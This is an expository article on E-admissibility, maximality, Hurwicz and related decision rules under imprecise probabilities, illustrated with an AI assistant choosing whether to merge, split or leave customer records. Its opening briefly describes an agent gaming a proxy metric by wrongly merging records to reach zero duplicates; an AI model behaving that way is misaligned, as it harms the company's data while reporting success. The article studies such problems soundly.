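# E-admissibility and maximality: decision rules that return a set of permissible actions

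## Choosing when several accounts of what matters remain possible

E-admissibility and maximality are decision rules for an agent that is unsure what its actions are worth, or how likely their consequences are, and has no good reason to settle on one answer. Statisticians, economists and philosophers developed them in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly with human decision-makers in mind. Both rules return a set of permissible actions, whereas many decision rules recommend a single action unless there is a tie. E-admissibility permits every action that is best under at least one of the possibilities the agent still takes seriously, and maximality permits every action that no single alternative beats under all of them.

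The rules are relevant to AI because a machine needs a measure of success, and that measure is usually a proxy, a quantity that designers can compute and that mostly tracks what people want. When the proxy differs from what people want, an agent that pursues the proxy hard can do a lot of damage without lowering its score. For example, an assistant that tries to reduce the number of duplicate entries in a database to zero can score perfectly by merging records that somebody needed to keep separate. One precaution is to have the agent keep several value hypotheses. A value hypothesis is a candidate account of what the agent's actions are worth, usually a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The hypotheses that the agent has not ruled out make up its admitted set. The drawback is that the agent now needs a way to choose when its hypotheses disagree.

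### The database example

A company asks an AI assistant to tidy its customer records. Some people who live at the same address share a record and others do not. The company may want one record per household (reading 1) or one per person (reading 2). The assistant can Merge the records of people who share an address, Split the shared records into individual ones, or Wait and leave the database alone. Merge has a value of 10 if reading 1 is right and −10 if reading 2 is, because it erases distinctions the company needs. Split has a value of −10 if reading 1 is right and 10 if reading 2 is. Wait causes a slight delay on either reading.

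The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by the weight the agent puts on the case in which it occurs. If reading 1 has weight w, reading 2 has weight 1 − w. Merge then has expected value 10w − 10(1 − w) = 20w − 10, Split has 10 − 20w, and Wait has −1 for every w.

If w were known, Merge would be best when w is above 0.5 and Split when it is below. At exactly 0.5 they would tie at 0, still ahead of Wait. But suppose we can tell only that neither reading is close to certain from the wording of the request and the company's earlier instructions, so w lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The admitted set is then every weight in that range, and each action has a range of expected values.

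| Action | Payoff under reading 1 | Payoff under reading 2 | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 10 | −10 | −8 | 8 |
| Split | −10 | 10 | −8 | 8 |
| Wait | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Anyone who insists on a single probability when only a range is known has to make one up, and that number can determine which option they choose. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%, with six bets on offer. One bet has the highest expected value if the probability of heads is below 2/5, a second if it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and a third if it is above 2/3.

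If an agent gives every case equal weight because it has no reason to favour one, its choice depends on how it divides up the cases. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, illustrates this with a choice among stocks under three economic scenarios. With equal weights, the fourth stock has the highest average payoff, at 41 against 40.3 for the second stock. If the first scenario is split in two according to whether there is life on Mars, the payoffs stay the same, but that scenario's share of the total weight rises from a third to a half, and the second stock wins by 42.5 to 36.25. Similarly, if the assistant distinguished two variants of reading 1 with identical payoffs, equal weights would put 2/3 on reading 1 and the assistant would merge the records.

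A range of probabilities can also arguably be the right state of mind. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) discusses charities that distribute mosquito nets. Saving children from malaria might raise the future population or, if parents respond by having fewer children, lower it, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. A precise probability for the overall effect would be far more precise than the evidence supports. *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) draws a related distinction. A person with an imprecise probability is committed to one number but cannot say which, whereas a person with an indeterminate probability declines to rule out any number in the range, and may be perfectly clear about that.

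### How pessimistic to be

An agent with a range of expected values for each action can still reach a single choice by deciding which part of the range to use. Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the action whose lowest expected value over the admitted set is highest. The technical literature calls this version Γ-maximin and keeps plain "maximin" for the case where the agent knows nothing about the probabilities. In the database example, the lowest expected values are −8, −8 and −1, so the assistant waits.

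That choice looks sensible here, but it has little to do with how small the loss from delay is. The assistant would still wait if the loss were 7.9. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (Pittarelli, 2013) gives a starker case, in which one action has an expected value between 4.8 and 6.0 and the other between 4.7 and 950. Maximin favours the first because its minimum is 0.1 higher. Mogensen objects that maximin makes people act as if the worst admissible estimate of each act were the correct one. On this view, rationality may allow that much pessimism, but it surely does not require it.

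In February 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed something less severe. The setting, as Pettigrew (2020), in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, describes it, was evidence too sparse to support any probabilities. The Hurwicz rule scores each action by a mixture of its worst and best values:

score = α × (lowest value) + (1 − α) × (highest value)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the pessimism weight. At α = 1 the rule is maximin, and at α = 0 only the best case counts. In some papers α is the weight on the best value instead, which reverses its meaning. Hurwicz's original rule used the payoffs in the worst and best states of the world. Pittarelli applies the same formula to ranges of expected value, which is the form the database example needs.

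Merge and Split each score −8α + 8(1 − α), which is 8 − 16α, and Wait scores −1. All three scores are equal when α is 9/16, or 0.5625. Below that value, Merge and Split tie for the highest score and the assistant does one or the other. Above it, the assistant waits. A designer who raises α from 0.55 to 0.57 therefore changes the assistant's choice from rewriting the customer database on a guess to leaving it alone.

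Nothing in the problem determines what α should be. The company's past requests are evidence about w, and more of them might narrow its range, but they don't show how much attention the assistant should pay to the bottom of whatever range is left. Pittarelli counts the adjustable setting as an advantage, since a user can match the degree of caution to the situation. That is reasonable for a person making their own decision, who can at least consult their own attitude to risk, but an assistant has to get its α from somebody else.

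Looking for a principle does not help much either. Denœux reports a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz that starts from four conditions on choice under complete ignorance. Roughly, the choice should not change when unchosen options are removed, when labels change, or when states are duplicated, and an action that is at least as good as another in every state should not lose to it. Under some further regularity assumptions, the choice can then depend only on each action's worst and best consequences. Denœux takes this as a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule. The theorem does rule out some alternatives. Equal weighting fails the condition on duplicated states, as the Mars case shows, and minimax regret, which compares each action with the best one available in each state, fails the condition on removing options. But the theorem does not fix α, and the choice depends heavily on it. With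 Denœux's payoffs, the third stock wins for any α below about 0.49, the fourth from there up to 0.975, and the first above that.

It is also not obvious that only the worst and best values should count. Pettigrew (2020), in *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, points out that the rule ignores everything in between. Suppose one action has a value of −8, 0 or 8 depending on the state of the world, and another has a value of −8, 5 or 8 in the same three states. The second is never worse and sometimes better, yet the two get the same Hurwicz score at every α. Pettigrew's generalised rule lets the intermediate values count by putting a separate weight on each position in the ranking from worst to best. This requires choosing more numbers, since a hundred states need a hundred weights, which must sum to one.

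Set-valued rules such as E-admissibility and maximality do not use α. The agent works out which actions its admitted set supports and stops there. In the database example, both rules permit Merge and Split but disagree about Wait. The main attraction of maximality, for which Mogensen cites Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, is that it does not add a preference between options that the agent's beliefs leave unranked.

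Troffaes also notes that the number of actions either rule permits gives some indication of how much the agent knows, because the set of permitted actions can shrink but never grow as the admitted set shrinks. Suppose the assistant finds an old email that narrows w to between 0.6 and 0.9. Merge is then worth at least 2 and Split at most −2, so both rules permit only Merge. Maximin, by contrast, usually selects a single action even under complete ignorance, so its output doesn't indicate how much the agent knows.

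The assistant must still merge the company's records, split them or leave them as they are. It needs a way to choose one action from the permitted set, and much of the case for these rules depends on whether that choice raises the question of pessimism again.

### Origins, and two kinds of uncertainty

E-admissibility has its roots in the same year as the Hurwicz rule. *Rational Decisions* (1992), a reprint of a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, summarises and generalises Wald's theory of statistical decisions. The paper grew out of a lecture Good gave to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. Troffaes cites a passage in it, alongside Levi's later work, as a source for E-admissibility. Levi developed the idea starting with *On Indeterminate Probabilities* in 1974, and built a general theory of rational choice around it.

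Levi traces the term "maximal" to Amartya Sen's 1970 book on social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book on statistical reasoning is a standard reference for sets of probabilities, adopted maximality as the test of which options a person may choose. Levi once allowed the rule in certain special cases, but stopped doing so after criticism from the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld.

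Most of this literature concerns uncertain probabilities. The set of probability distributions that an agent has not ruled out is a credal set, and authors often assume that it is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that is unsure what a company values, because an expected value is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities and can vary with either one. The weight w could be the probability that the company meant reading 1, or the importance of household records relative to individual ones in a company that cares about both and has never decided how much. Merge is worth 20w − 10 in either case. Levi's framework allows probabilities and utilities to vary at once by pairing every admitted probability distribution with every admitted utility function. Each pair gives an expected value for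 every action.

Levi acknowledges that when every probability function is paired with every utility function, an option that everyone recommends can lose its unanimous support. For example, two advisers may both recommend holding a picnic, one because he expects rain and loves it, the other because he expects sunshine and hates rain. The full set of pairs also combines expecting rain with hating it, which neither adviser does, and that pair favors staying at home. Levi regards this as a serious objection but thinks it has an answer.

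When utilities are uncertain, their scales can also matter. The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales, so multiplying every payoff under reading 2 by 100 leaves the ranking of actions under that reading unchanged. But it changes the rankings under mixtures of the two readings, making Split the best action at every w from 0.1 to 0.9. An agent that mixes value hypotheses, or applies maximin or the Hurwicz rule across them, therefore needs a way to compare a point of value under one with a point under another. E-admissibility and maximality don't require this if the assistant keeps the two readings separate, because they then compare actions only within each reading.

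## How the two rules work and where they disagree

E-admissibility and maximality both compare actions one hypothesis at a time. Under E-admissibility, an action is permissible if there is a single admitted hypothesis under which it is at least as good as every rival. Maximality requires only that, for each rival, the action is at least as good under some admitted hypothesis, which can differ from one rival to the next.

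Let M be the admitted set, A the menu of available actions, and E_P(a) the expected value of action a under hypothesis P. The sign ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every".

Action a is E-admissible if: ∃P ∈ M ∀b ∈ A: E_P(a) ≥ E_P(b)

Action a is maximal if: ∀b ∈ A ∃P ∈ M: E_P(a) ≥ E_P(b)

The two formulas have the same parts in a different order, much like "some key opens every door", which requires a master key, and "every door has some key that opens it", which does not.

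In the database example, Wait is worth −1 at every weight w. It is at least as good as Merge when w is 0.45 or less, and at least as good as Split when w is 0.55 or more. The admitted range, 0.1 to 0.9, includes weights of both kinds, so neither Merge nor Split is better than Wait at every admitted weight, and Wait is maximal. But Wait is not E-admissible, because there is no weight at which it is at least as good as both Merge and Split. Merge is best at 0.9 and Split is best at 0.1, so both rules permit Merge and Split.

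Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, picture the admitted set as a committee of experts. E-admissibility lets a politician do only what at least one expert thinks best overall. Maximality requires only that, for each alternative, at least one expert prefers the proposed action to it, and this can be a different expert each time. An expert who thinks the company probably wants one record per person would rather wait than merge, and one who thinks it probably wants one per household would rather wait than split. No expert ranks waiting first, so maximality permits waiting but E-admissibility does not.

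Some versions of both rules, including Troffaes's, first remove any action if another does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. This matters only if a hypothesis gives some state a probability of zero. For example, if the assistant allowed w = 1, a careless version of Merge that scored 10 under reading 1 and −20 under reading 2 would tie with Merge at that weight and, without this step, count as E-admissible. With w at most 0.9, the step makes no difference.

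### Six bets on a coin

The six bets on Troffaes's coin, whose probability of heads, p, lies between 0.28 and 0.70, go by the name of gambles in the technical literature. Their payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4p | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + p | 2.28 | 2.70 |
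| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5p | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4p − 0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Gamble 2 is best for p below 2/5, gamble 3 for p between 2/5 and 2/3, and gamble 1 for p above 2/3, so these three are the E-admissible gambles. Gamble 3 is not the best bet if the coin lands heads or if it lands tails, but it is the best bet for someone who thinks the two are about equally likely. A hedge can therefore be E-admissible, provided it is the best bet for at least one value of p under consideration.

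Maximality also permits gamble 5, because no other gamble is better than it at every p in the range. Gamble 5 is at least as good as gamble 2 when p is 0.4125 or more, and at least as good as gamble 3 when p is 0.35 or less, so there is no p at which it is at least as good as both. Gambles 1 and 6 are better than gamble 5 only when heads is fairly likely, and gamble 4 never is. Maximality excludes gamble 4, which is worse than gamble 5 by at least 0.05 at every p, and gamble 6, which is worse than gamble 1 by at least 0.02 at every p.

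A cruder rule, interval dominance, excludes an action only when its highest expected value is below some rival's lowest. The highest minimum is gamble 5's 2.35. Only gamble 4, which never gets above 2.30, stays below that, so interval dominance permits gambles 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Gamble 6 survives because its range overlaps almost completely with gamble 1's, even though gamble 1 is better at every p. Denœux regards the permitted set as arguably too large, because an action passes if, for every rival, its value under some hypothesis P is at least the rival's value under some hypothesis Q, and P and Q need not be the same. When the hypotheses are about values, interval dominance also needs a common scale for them, because it compares one action under reading 1 with another under reading 2.

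Maximin picks gamble 5, and maximax, the optimistic counterpart that goes by the highest expected value, picks gamble 2. The Hurwicz rule moves between these two as the pessimism weight α goes from 0 to 1. The scores that matter are:

- gamble 1: 2.80 − 1.68α
- gamble 2: 2.88 − 1.68α
- gamble 3: 2.70 − 0.42α
- gamble 5: 2.35

Gamble 2 has the highest score when α is below 1/7, gamble 3 when α is between 1/7 and 5/6, and gamble 5 when α is above 5/6. Gamble 1 always scores 0.08 less than gamble 2, so it never has the highest score.

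| Rule | Gambles permitted or selected |
|---|---|
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Maximin | 5 |
| Maximax | 2 |
| Hurwicz, depending on α | 2, 3 or 5 |

In the example, the E-admissible actions differ from the ones that people with different degrees of pessimism, set by α, would choose under the Hurwicz rule. E-admissibility forbids gamble 5, which very pessimistic people would take, and permits gamble 1, which nobody using the Hurwicz rule would take. This is because the Hurwicz rule uses only the two ends of each gamble's range and ignores which p produces them. Gamble 1 does well exactly where gamble 2 does badly, and someone who came to believe that heads had a probability of 0.7 would want it.

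### The argument from mixing

The case against gamble 5 is that a mixture of other gambles is better. Suppose a random device selects gamble 2 with probability 20% and gamble 3 with probability 80%. If the coin lands heads, the average payoff is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If it lands tails, the average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4. The mixture is therefore worth 2.4 whatever p is, while gamble 5 is worth 2.35. Troffaes tentatively concludes that gamble 5 should not count as optimal.

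This kind of argument does not work against E-admissibility. The expected value of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected values of the actions in it, so an action that is at least as good as all of them under a single hypothesis is also at least as good as the mixture under that hypothesis.

Someone might object that the mixture pays 0, 2, 3 or 4, never 2.4, whereas gamble 5 pays 2.35 for certain. The usual reply is that the payoffs are utilities, which already reflect how the person feels about risk. If they would give up something to avoid the spread, the numbers in the table are wrong. A different worry is that the mixture was not one of the available options, and I find nothing in the example to settle it.

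 If the agent cannot randomise, or may not, it is unclear why a mixture it could never choose should count against gamble 5.

A mixture of permissible gambles is not always permissible. A fair coin toss between gambles 1 and 2 is worth 2 at every p, and gamble 3 is worth at least 2.28, so neither rule permits the toss, even though both permit gambles 1 and 2. Jansen and colleagues prove in general that a mixture is E-admissible exactly when, under at least one admitted hypothesis, all the gambles in it tie for best. Gambles 2 and 3 tie for best at p = 2/5 and gambles 1 and 3 at p = 2/3, but gambles 1 and 2 never do.

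In the database example, a fair coin toss between Merge and Split is worth 0 at every w, and Wait is worth −1. E-admissibility excludes Wait whenever it is worth less than 0, because even at w = 0.5 Merge and Split are both worth 0. Maximality keeps Wait unless it is worth less than −8, when Merge and Split each beat it at every admitted weight.

The loss from a wrong guess matters much more. Suppose that merging or splitting wrongly loses 12 instead of 10. At w = 0.5, Merge and Split are then worth 5 − 6 = −1, the same as Wait, so Wait becomes E-admissible. If the loss is larger than 12, Wait is strictly the best action at that weight. So E-admissibility excludes Wait in the original example because the harm from a wrong guess is no larger than the benefit from a right one. A designer who is uneasy about an assistant that guesses instead of waiting may really be uneasy about those payoffs.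 The discussion of default actions covers what happens when a rule excludes the cautious action.

Jansen and colleagues also propose a compromise between the two rules. As in maximality, the hypothesis can change from rival to rival, but only within a distance ε, where the distance between two probability distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The rule is E-admissibility at ε = 0 and maximality for a large enough ε. Wait matches or beats Merge when the weight is at most 0.45, and Split when it is at least 0.55. The closest such weights differ by 0.1 on each reading, so Wait is permissible once ε reaches 0.2. Gamble 5 becomes permissible at 0.125.

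Their example has two actions that tie under maximin and are both maximal but not E-admissible. The first passes at ε = 0.2, while the second still fails at 0.3 and passes at 0.6. They suggest this is a reason to prefer the first. The rule is useful for measuring how close an action comes to being E-admissible, but anyone who uses it to choose has to set ε, and the evidence about the company's wishes is no more help in setting ε than in setting α.

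### How the permitted sets fit together

Troffaes proves that the nesting of the sets in the coin example holds in general. Every maximax choice is E-admissible, every E-admissible action is maximal, and every maximal action passes interval dominance. Every maximin choice is maximal but not necessarily E-admissible. The proofs are short if the admitted set is closed, so that each action reaches its highest and lowest values under some admitted hypothesis.

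1. **E-admissible actions are maximal.** If a is best under P, then P will serve against every rival.
2. **Maximal actions pass interval dominance.** Take any rival b, and a hypothesis P under which a is at least as good. The highest value of a is at least its value under P, which is at least b's value under P, which is at least b's lowest value. So b's range cannot lie entirely above a's.
3. **Maximax choices are E-admissible.** Let a be the maximax choice and P the hypothesis under which a reaches its highest value. Under P, no rival can exceed its own highest value, and that is no higher than a's.
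4. **Maximin choices are maximal.** Let a be the maximin choice, b any rival, and P the hypothesis under which b reaches its lowest value. The lowest value of a is at least as high as that, so a is at least as good as b under P.

The proofs for maximax and maximin are similar but use different hypotheses. The maximax proof uses the hypothesis most favourable to a, which is the same for every rival b. The maximin proof uses the hypothesis least favourable to b, which changes with b. Gamble 5 needs a high p to do at least as well as gamble 2 and a low p to do at least as well as gamble 3, so it is maximal but not E-admissible.

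The Hurwicz rule also selects only maximal options, at every α. If b beats a under every hypothesis in a closed set, then b has both a higher lowest value and a higher highest value, and therefore a higher score. Narrowing the options by maximality before applying the Hurwicz rule therefore leads to the same choice as applying the Hurwicz rule alone. Narrowing them by E-admissibility might change the choice, because it removes gamble 5, which a pessimistic agent would otherwise choose.

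The two rules agree whenever there are only two actions. With a single rival, it makes no difference whether the hypothesis may change from one rival to the next. They can agree on longer menus as well. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, give an example with three states and five actions:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
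|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

State 1 has a probability between 0.1 and 0.35, state 2 between 0.2 and 0.4, and state 3 between 0.35 and 0.65. Both rules permit actions 1, 2 and 3. Action 3, the safe choice that maximin selects, is also E-admissible here. With probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45, for instance, it is worth 5, while action 1 is worth 4.9 and action 2 is worth 4.85.

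The rules also agree when the admitted set is closed and convex and the menu is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Walley proved this, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove it again and extend it in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. To see why it holds, suppose that some action a is not best under any admitted hypothesis, and consider a game. One player picks a mixture of actions, an opponent picks an admitted hypothesis, and the first player's score is the mixture's expected value minus a's. Whatever hypothesis the opponent picks, some action gives a score above zero. The minimax theorem then guarantees that a single mixture scores above zero against every admitted hypothesis. The convex menu contains that mixture, so a is not maximal.

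Schervish and colleagues show that the winning mixture can always be made from E-admissible actions alone. In the coin example it combines gambles 2 and 3, and in the database example it combines Merge and Split.

With a closed, convex admitted set, the two rules disagree only because they treat mixtures differently. E-admissibility in effect compares each action with every mixture, even those that cannot be chosen, while maximality compares it only with the options actually available. A company could reasonably forbid its assistant to choose at random between actions on the customer database. Maximality would then permit Wait, but E-admissibility would still exclude it. Defenders of E-admissibility can correctly say that Wait is not the best action at any admitted weight, but the assistant does not know which weight is right, and neither Merge nor Split is better than Wait at all of them.

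E-admissibility and maximality both pass one common test of rationality, which is to avoid Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by itself, that together lose money whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues prove that both rules, as well as maximin, avoid Dutch books made up of favourable bets, meaning bets that the rule permits taking and forbids declining. Each favourable bet has a positive expected value under every admitted hypothesis, so the sum of several does too and cannot lose in every state.

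### Missing edges and gaps

An admitted set that is not closed lacks part of its boundary. For example, saying that w lies between 0.1 and 0.9 doesn't specify whether w can be 0.1. This usually doesn't matter, but it can determine whether an action is maximal. Suppose the delay makes Wait worth exactly −8 at every weight, while Merge is worth −8 at w = 0.1 and more at every higher weight. If 0.1 is admitted, Merge only ties with Wait there, so Wait is maximal. If w must be above 0.1, Merge beats Wait under every admitted weight, so Wait is not maximal.

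Maximin treats Merge and Wait as equally good in both cases because it uses the limit that Merge's value approaches. Schervish and colleagues use a similar example to show that, when the set is not closed, maximin can violate the basic requirement to reject an action if another is better under every admitted hypothesis. E-admissibility and maximality meet this requirement for any set.

Missing edges can also break the agreement between the two rules on convex menus. Schervish and colleagues show that the agreement survives if the set is open, with its whole boundary missing, and the menu consists of finitely many actions and their mixtures. It can fail if only part of the boundary is missing. Their example has three states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and three options:

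- f₁ pays 0.2 in every state, so its expected value is 0.2.
- f₂ pays 1 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is p₁.
- g pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states, so its expected value is 0.2 + p₂ − 2p₁.

The admitted set contains the distributions in which p₁ is at most 1/3 and p₂ is at most 2p₁, except those on the line p₂ = 2p₁ with p₁ at most 0.2. Option g is as good as f₁ only on that line. On the part of the line that remains, p₁ is above 0.2, so f₂ is better than g. Hence g is never best and is not E-admissible. Yet no mixture of f₁ and f₂ is better than g everywhere in the set. Pure f₁ ties with g on the remaining part of the line. Any mixture that includes f₂ is worth less than 0.2 when p₁ is below 0.2, while the value of g approaches 0.2 near the missing part of the line, so g is better than the mixture there. Therefore g is maximal even when all mixtures are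 available.

If the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is put back, g becomes E-admissible because all three options are worth 0.2 under it. Maximality gives the same answer with or without that distribution. Schervish and colleagues take this as a sign that E-admissibility is sensitive to differences in belief that comparing pairs of options cannot reveal. They are right, but the extra sensitivity would be of little use in practice, because it is hard to imagine evidence that would rule out one exact distribution and none of its neighbours.

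Gaps in the middle of the set matter much more. Suppose the range for the coin came from two experts, one who says p is 0.28 and one who says it is 0.70, and the agent admits only those two numbers. Gamble 2 is best at 0.28 and gamble 1 at 0.70, so E-admissibility no longer permits gamble 3. Maximality still permits gambles 1, 2, 3 and 5. The difference between two gambles' expected values changes at a constant rate as p rises, so a gamble that beats another at both ends also beats it everywhere in between. Troffaes (2009), in *Finite Approximations to Coherent Choice*, notes more generally that comparisons between pairs depend only on the extreme points of the set after its gaps are filled in and its boundary is added.

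The effect is stronger when the hypotheses are whole accounts of what the company wants. Suppose the assistant considers readings 1 and 2 separately and allows no weighted mixture of them. Merge is best under reading 1 and Split under reading 2, so these are the only E-admissible actions, even if the loss from a wrong guess is 1,000 instead of 10. A hedge that is second best under both readings is never E-admissible in this setting, however bad the alternatives could be. Maximality permits Wait in all these cases.

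The same fact qualifies a claim Jansen and colleagues make in passing, that under complete ignorance, when every probability distribution is admitted, E-admissibility permits every act that no other act dominates in every state. The claim holds only if mixtures count as possible dominators. Neither Merge nor Split dominates Wait, but Wait is not E-admissible even if w can be anything from 0 to 1.

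Whether to fill the gaps is therefore a substantive choice for anyone using E-admissibility. Schervish and colleagues acknowledge that the convexity of the admitted set is controversial, and they restrict their paper to fixed utilities, where they think convexity is not controversial. When the values are uncertain, filling the gap between two readings means allowing that the company might want some compromise between them.

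### The cost of computing the permitted set

Two groups showed independently in 2005 that computing E-admissibility does not require a search through infinitely many probability distributions. Researchers had thought it would be much harder to compute than maximality because it seemed to require such a search. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, take one action at a time and look for a distribution that makes it best.

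Checking whether an action is E-admissible is a linear program, which means maximizing or minimizing a linear expression under linear constraints. Standard software solves these quickly. The unknowns are the probabilities of the states. The constraints keep these probabilities inside the admitted set and require the action to be at least as good as each of its rivals. If some distribution satisfies all the constraints, the action is E-admissible. For gamble 5, the constraints include p ≥ 0.4125 and p ≤ 0.35, which no distribution can satisfy, so gamble 5 is not E-admissible. Checking a menu of n actions takes n linear programs.

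Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, arrived at the same test for problems in which an agent makes several choices in a row. They stress that the method does not need a list of the admitted set's corners, which can be very long. In their later paper, they credit the underlying idea to earlier work by Henry Kyburg and Pittarelli, which had attracted little notice because it was not about the amount of computation required.

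For n actions, maximality takes up to n² − n linear programs. For each pair of actions, the agent computes the lowest and highest expected values of the difference between them, and rules out one of the two if the lowest is above zero or the highest is below zero. With 100 actions, maximality takes up to 9,900 programs and E-admissibility takes 100, although each E-admissibility program is larger because it has a constraint for every rival action. Denœux instead describes E-admissibility as needing much more computation than maximality. He works with belief functions, a special kind of credal set for which a simple formula gives the lowest expected value, so maximality needs no linear programs.

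Interval dominance is a useful filter because it never discards an action that maximality or E-admissibility would permit. It needs only the lowest and highest values of each action, which take about 2n programs to compute. The algorithms in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) apply interval dominance first, then test the surviving actions for maximality, dropping each action from all later comparisons once it fails. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021) extends the work to the rules in its title.

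If the agent may randomise, finding every E-admissible mixture takes more work, because one must find which groups of actions can tie for best. Troffaes puts the worst case at n! linear programs for n actions, which is over 3.6 million for ten actions, though the number is usually far smaller. The Hurwicz rule also becomes harder to apply. Utkin and Augustin's method for it solves either one linear program for each corner of the admitted set or a large number of programs of another kind. In their small example, with α = 0.6, the best choice is to take one action with probability 8/9 and the other with probability 1/9. This mixture scores 4.29, while the better single action scores 4.2.

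These counts assume that linear constraints describe the admitted set. This assumption fails if the set has gaps or an irregular shape, or if probabilities and utilities are both uncertain, because an expected value then multiplies one unknown by another. A computer may then have to replace the set with a finite list of representative points. In *Finite Approximations to Coherent Choice*, Troffaes gives upper bounds on the length of that list. If every admitted distribution has to be within a distance of 0.1 of some point on the list, about 13,000 points are enough for four states, but the bound for eight states is about 6 billion. To be sure of keeping every E-admissible action, the computer must also keep actions that narrowly miss being best at some point on the list. In the database example, a tolerance of 0.1 would be too coarse to exclude Wait, because it falls short by only 1 at w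 = 0.5 and the payoffs span 20.

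## What it means for a rule to permit several actions

When a rule permits both Merge and Split, the two actions may be equally good, so the assistant could choose between them at random without loss. They may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. Or the assistant may not have finished deciding, because it lacks information that would rank them. E-admissibility and maximality return the same kind of set in all three cases, although the sensible next step differs.

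In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Seamus Bradley contrasts a strong and a weak interpretation of the permitted set. On the strong interpretation, all the options in the set are tied for best, and a person should be happy to take any of them. On the weak interpretation, the options outside the set have a real flaw, but this implies nothing about how the options inside it compare. For example, a vegetarian who rules out every meat dish on a menu may still have a favourite among the remaining dishes. In *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) adopt a version of the weak interpretation, on which the model contains too little information to justify a choice among the remaining options.

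### The small-improvement test

Merge and Split are not equally good, even though both rules permit them. If they were, anything better than Merge would also be better than Split, and both rules would exclude Split once such an option was available. Suppose the assistant finds Merge+, a slightly tidier way to merge records that is worth 0.1 more than Merge under both readings. Its expected value is 20w − 9.9. At w = 0.1, Split is worth 8 and Merge+ is worth −7.9, so both rules still permit Split. The bonus would have to exceed 16 for either rule to exclude Split.

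If the assistant knew that w was 0.5, Merge and Split would tie at 0, and a bonus of 0.1 for either action would make it the better choice. The Hurwicz rule also gives the two actions equal scores when w is only known to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Merge+ scores 0.1 more than Split at every pessimism weight, so an assistant that was going to rewrite the database anyway would choose Merge+ over Split because of that difference.

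The test does not separate incomparable options from an unfinished decision, because a small bonus doesn't settle the choice in either case. The two differ in whether there is anything left to find out. If w is the probability that the company meant one record per household, an old email might reveal the answer, but no email can do so if w is the relative importance of two goals that the company has never weighed against each other.

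A permitted set can also contain options that are hard to endorse. Bradley imagines a coin of completely unknown bias and two bets. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and the other pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny sum whatever happens. Both rules permit the second bet, since it is better if the coin never lands heads. Bradley concludes that passing the maximality test is necessary for a reasonable choice but not sufficient. The example depends on treating extreme biases as possible. With Troffaes's coin, whose probability of heads is at least 0.28, neither rule permits the second bet unless the sure payment is about 28 pence or more.

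### Consistency from one menu to the next

A choice function takes a menu of options and returns the subset that may be chosen. E-admissibility and maximality each define a choice function once the admitted set is fixed. Economists and philosophers have proposed several conditions on how a choice function's selections from different menus should be related. The names of these conditions below mostly follow Bradley.

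| Condition | What it requires | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction consistency | An option that is permissible on a long menu stays permissible on a shorter one | Meets it | Meets it |
| Path independence | Shortlisting from parts of a menu, then choosing from the shortlists, gives the same result as choosing from the whole | Meets it | Meets it |
| Independence | Mixing every option with the same extra option, in the same proportion, changes nothing | Meets it | Meets it |
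| Union consistency | An option that is permissible on each of two menus is permissible on the combined menu | Fails it | Meets it |
| Mixing | An option that fails when mixtures are available also fails when they are not | Meets it | Fails it |
| All-or-nothing | New options that displace one permissible option displace all the old ones | Fails it | Fails it |

A diner violates contraction consistency by choosing chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switching to steak on hearing that the fish has run out. Neither E-admissibility nor maximality can produce such a switch. Under E-admissibility, an action that is best under some hypothesis is still best under it when other actions are removed, and under maximality, an action that no rival beats on the longer menu is still unbeaten on the shorter one.

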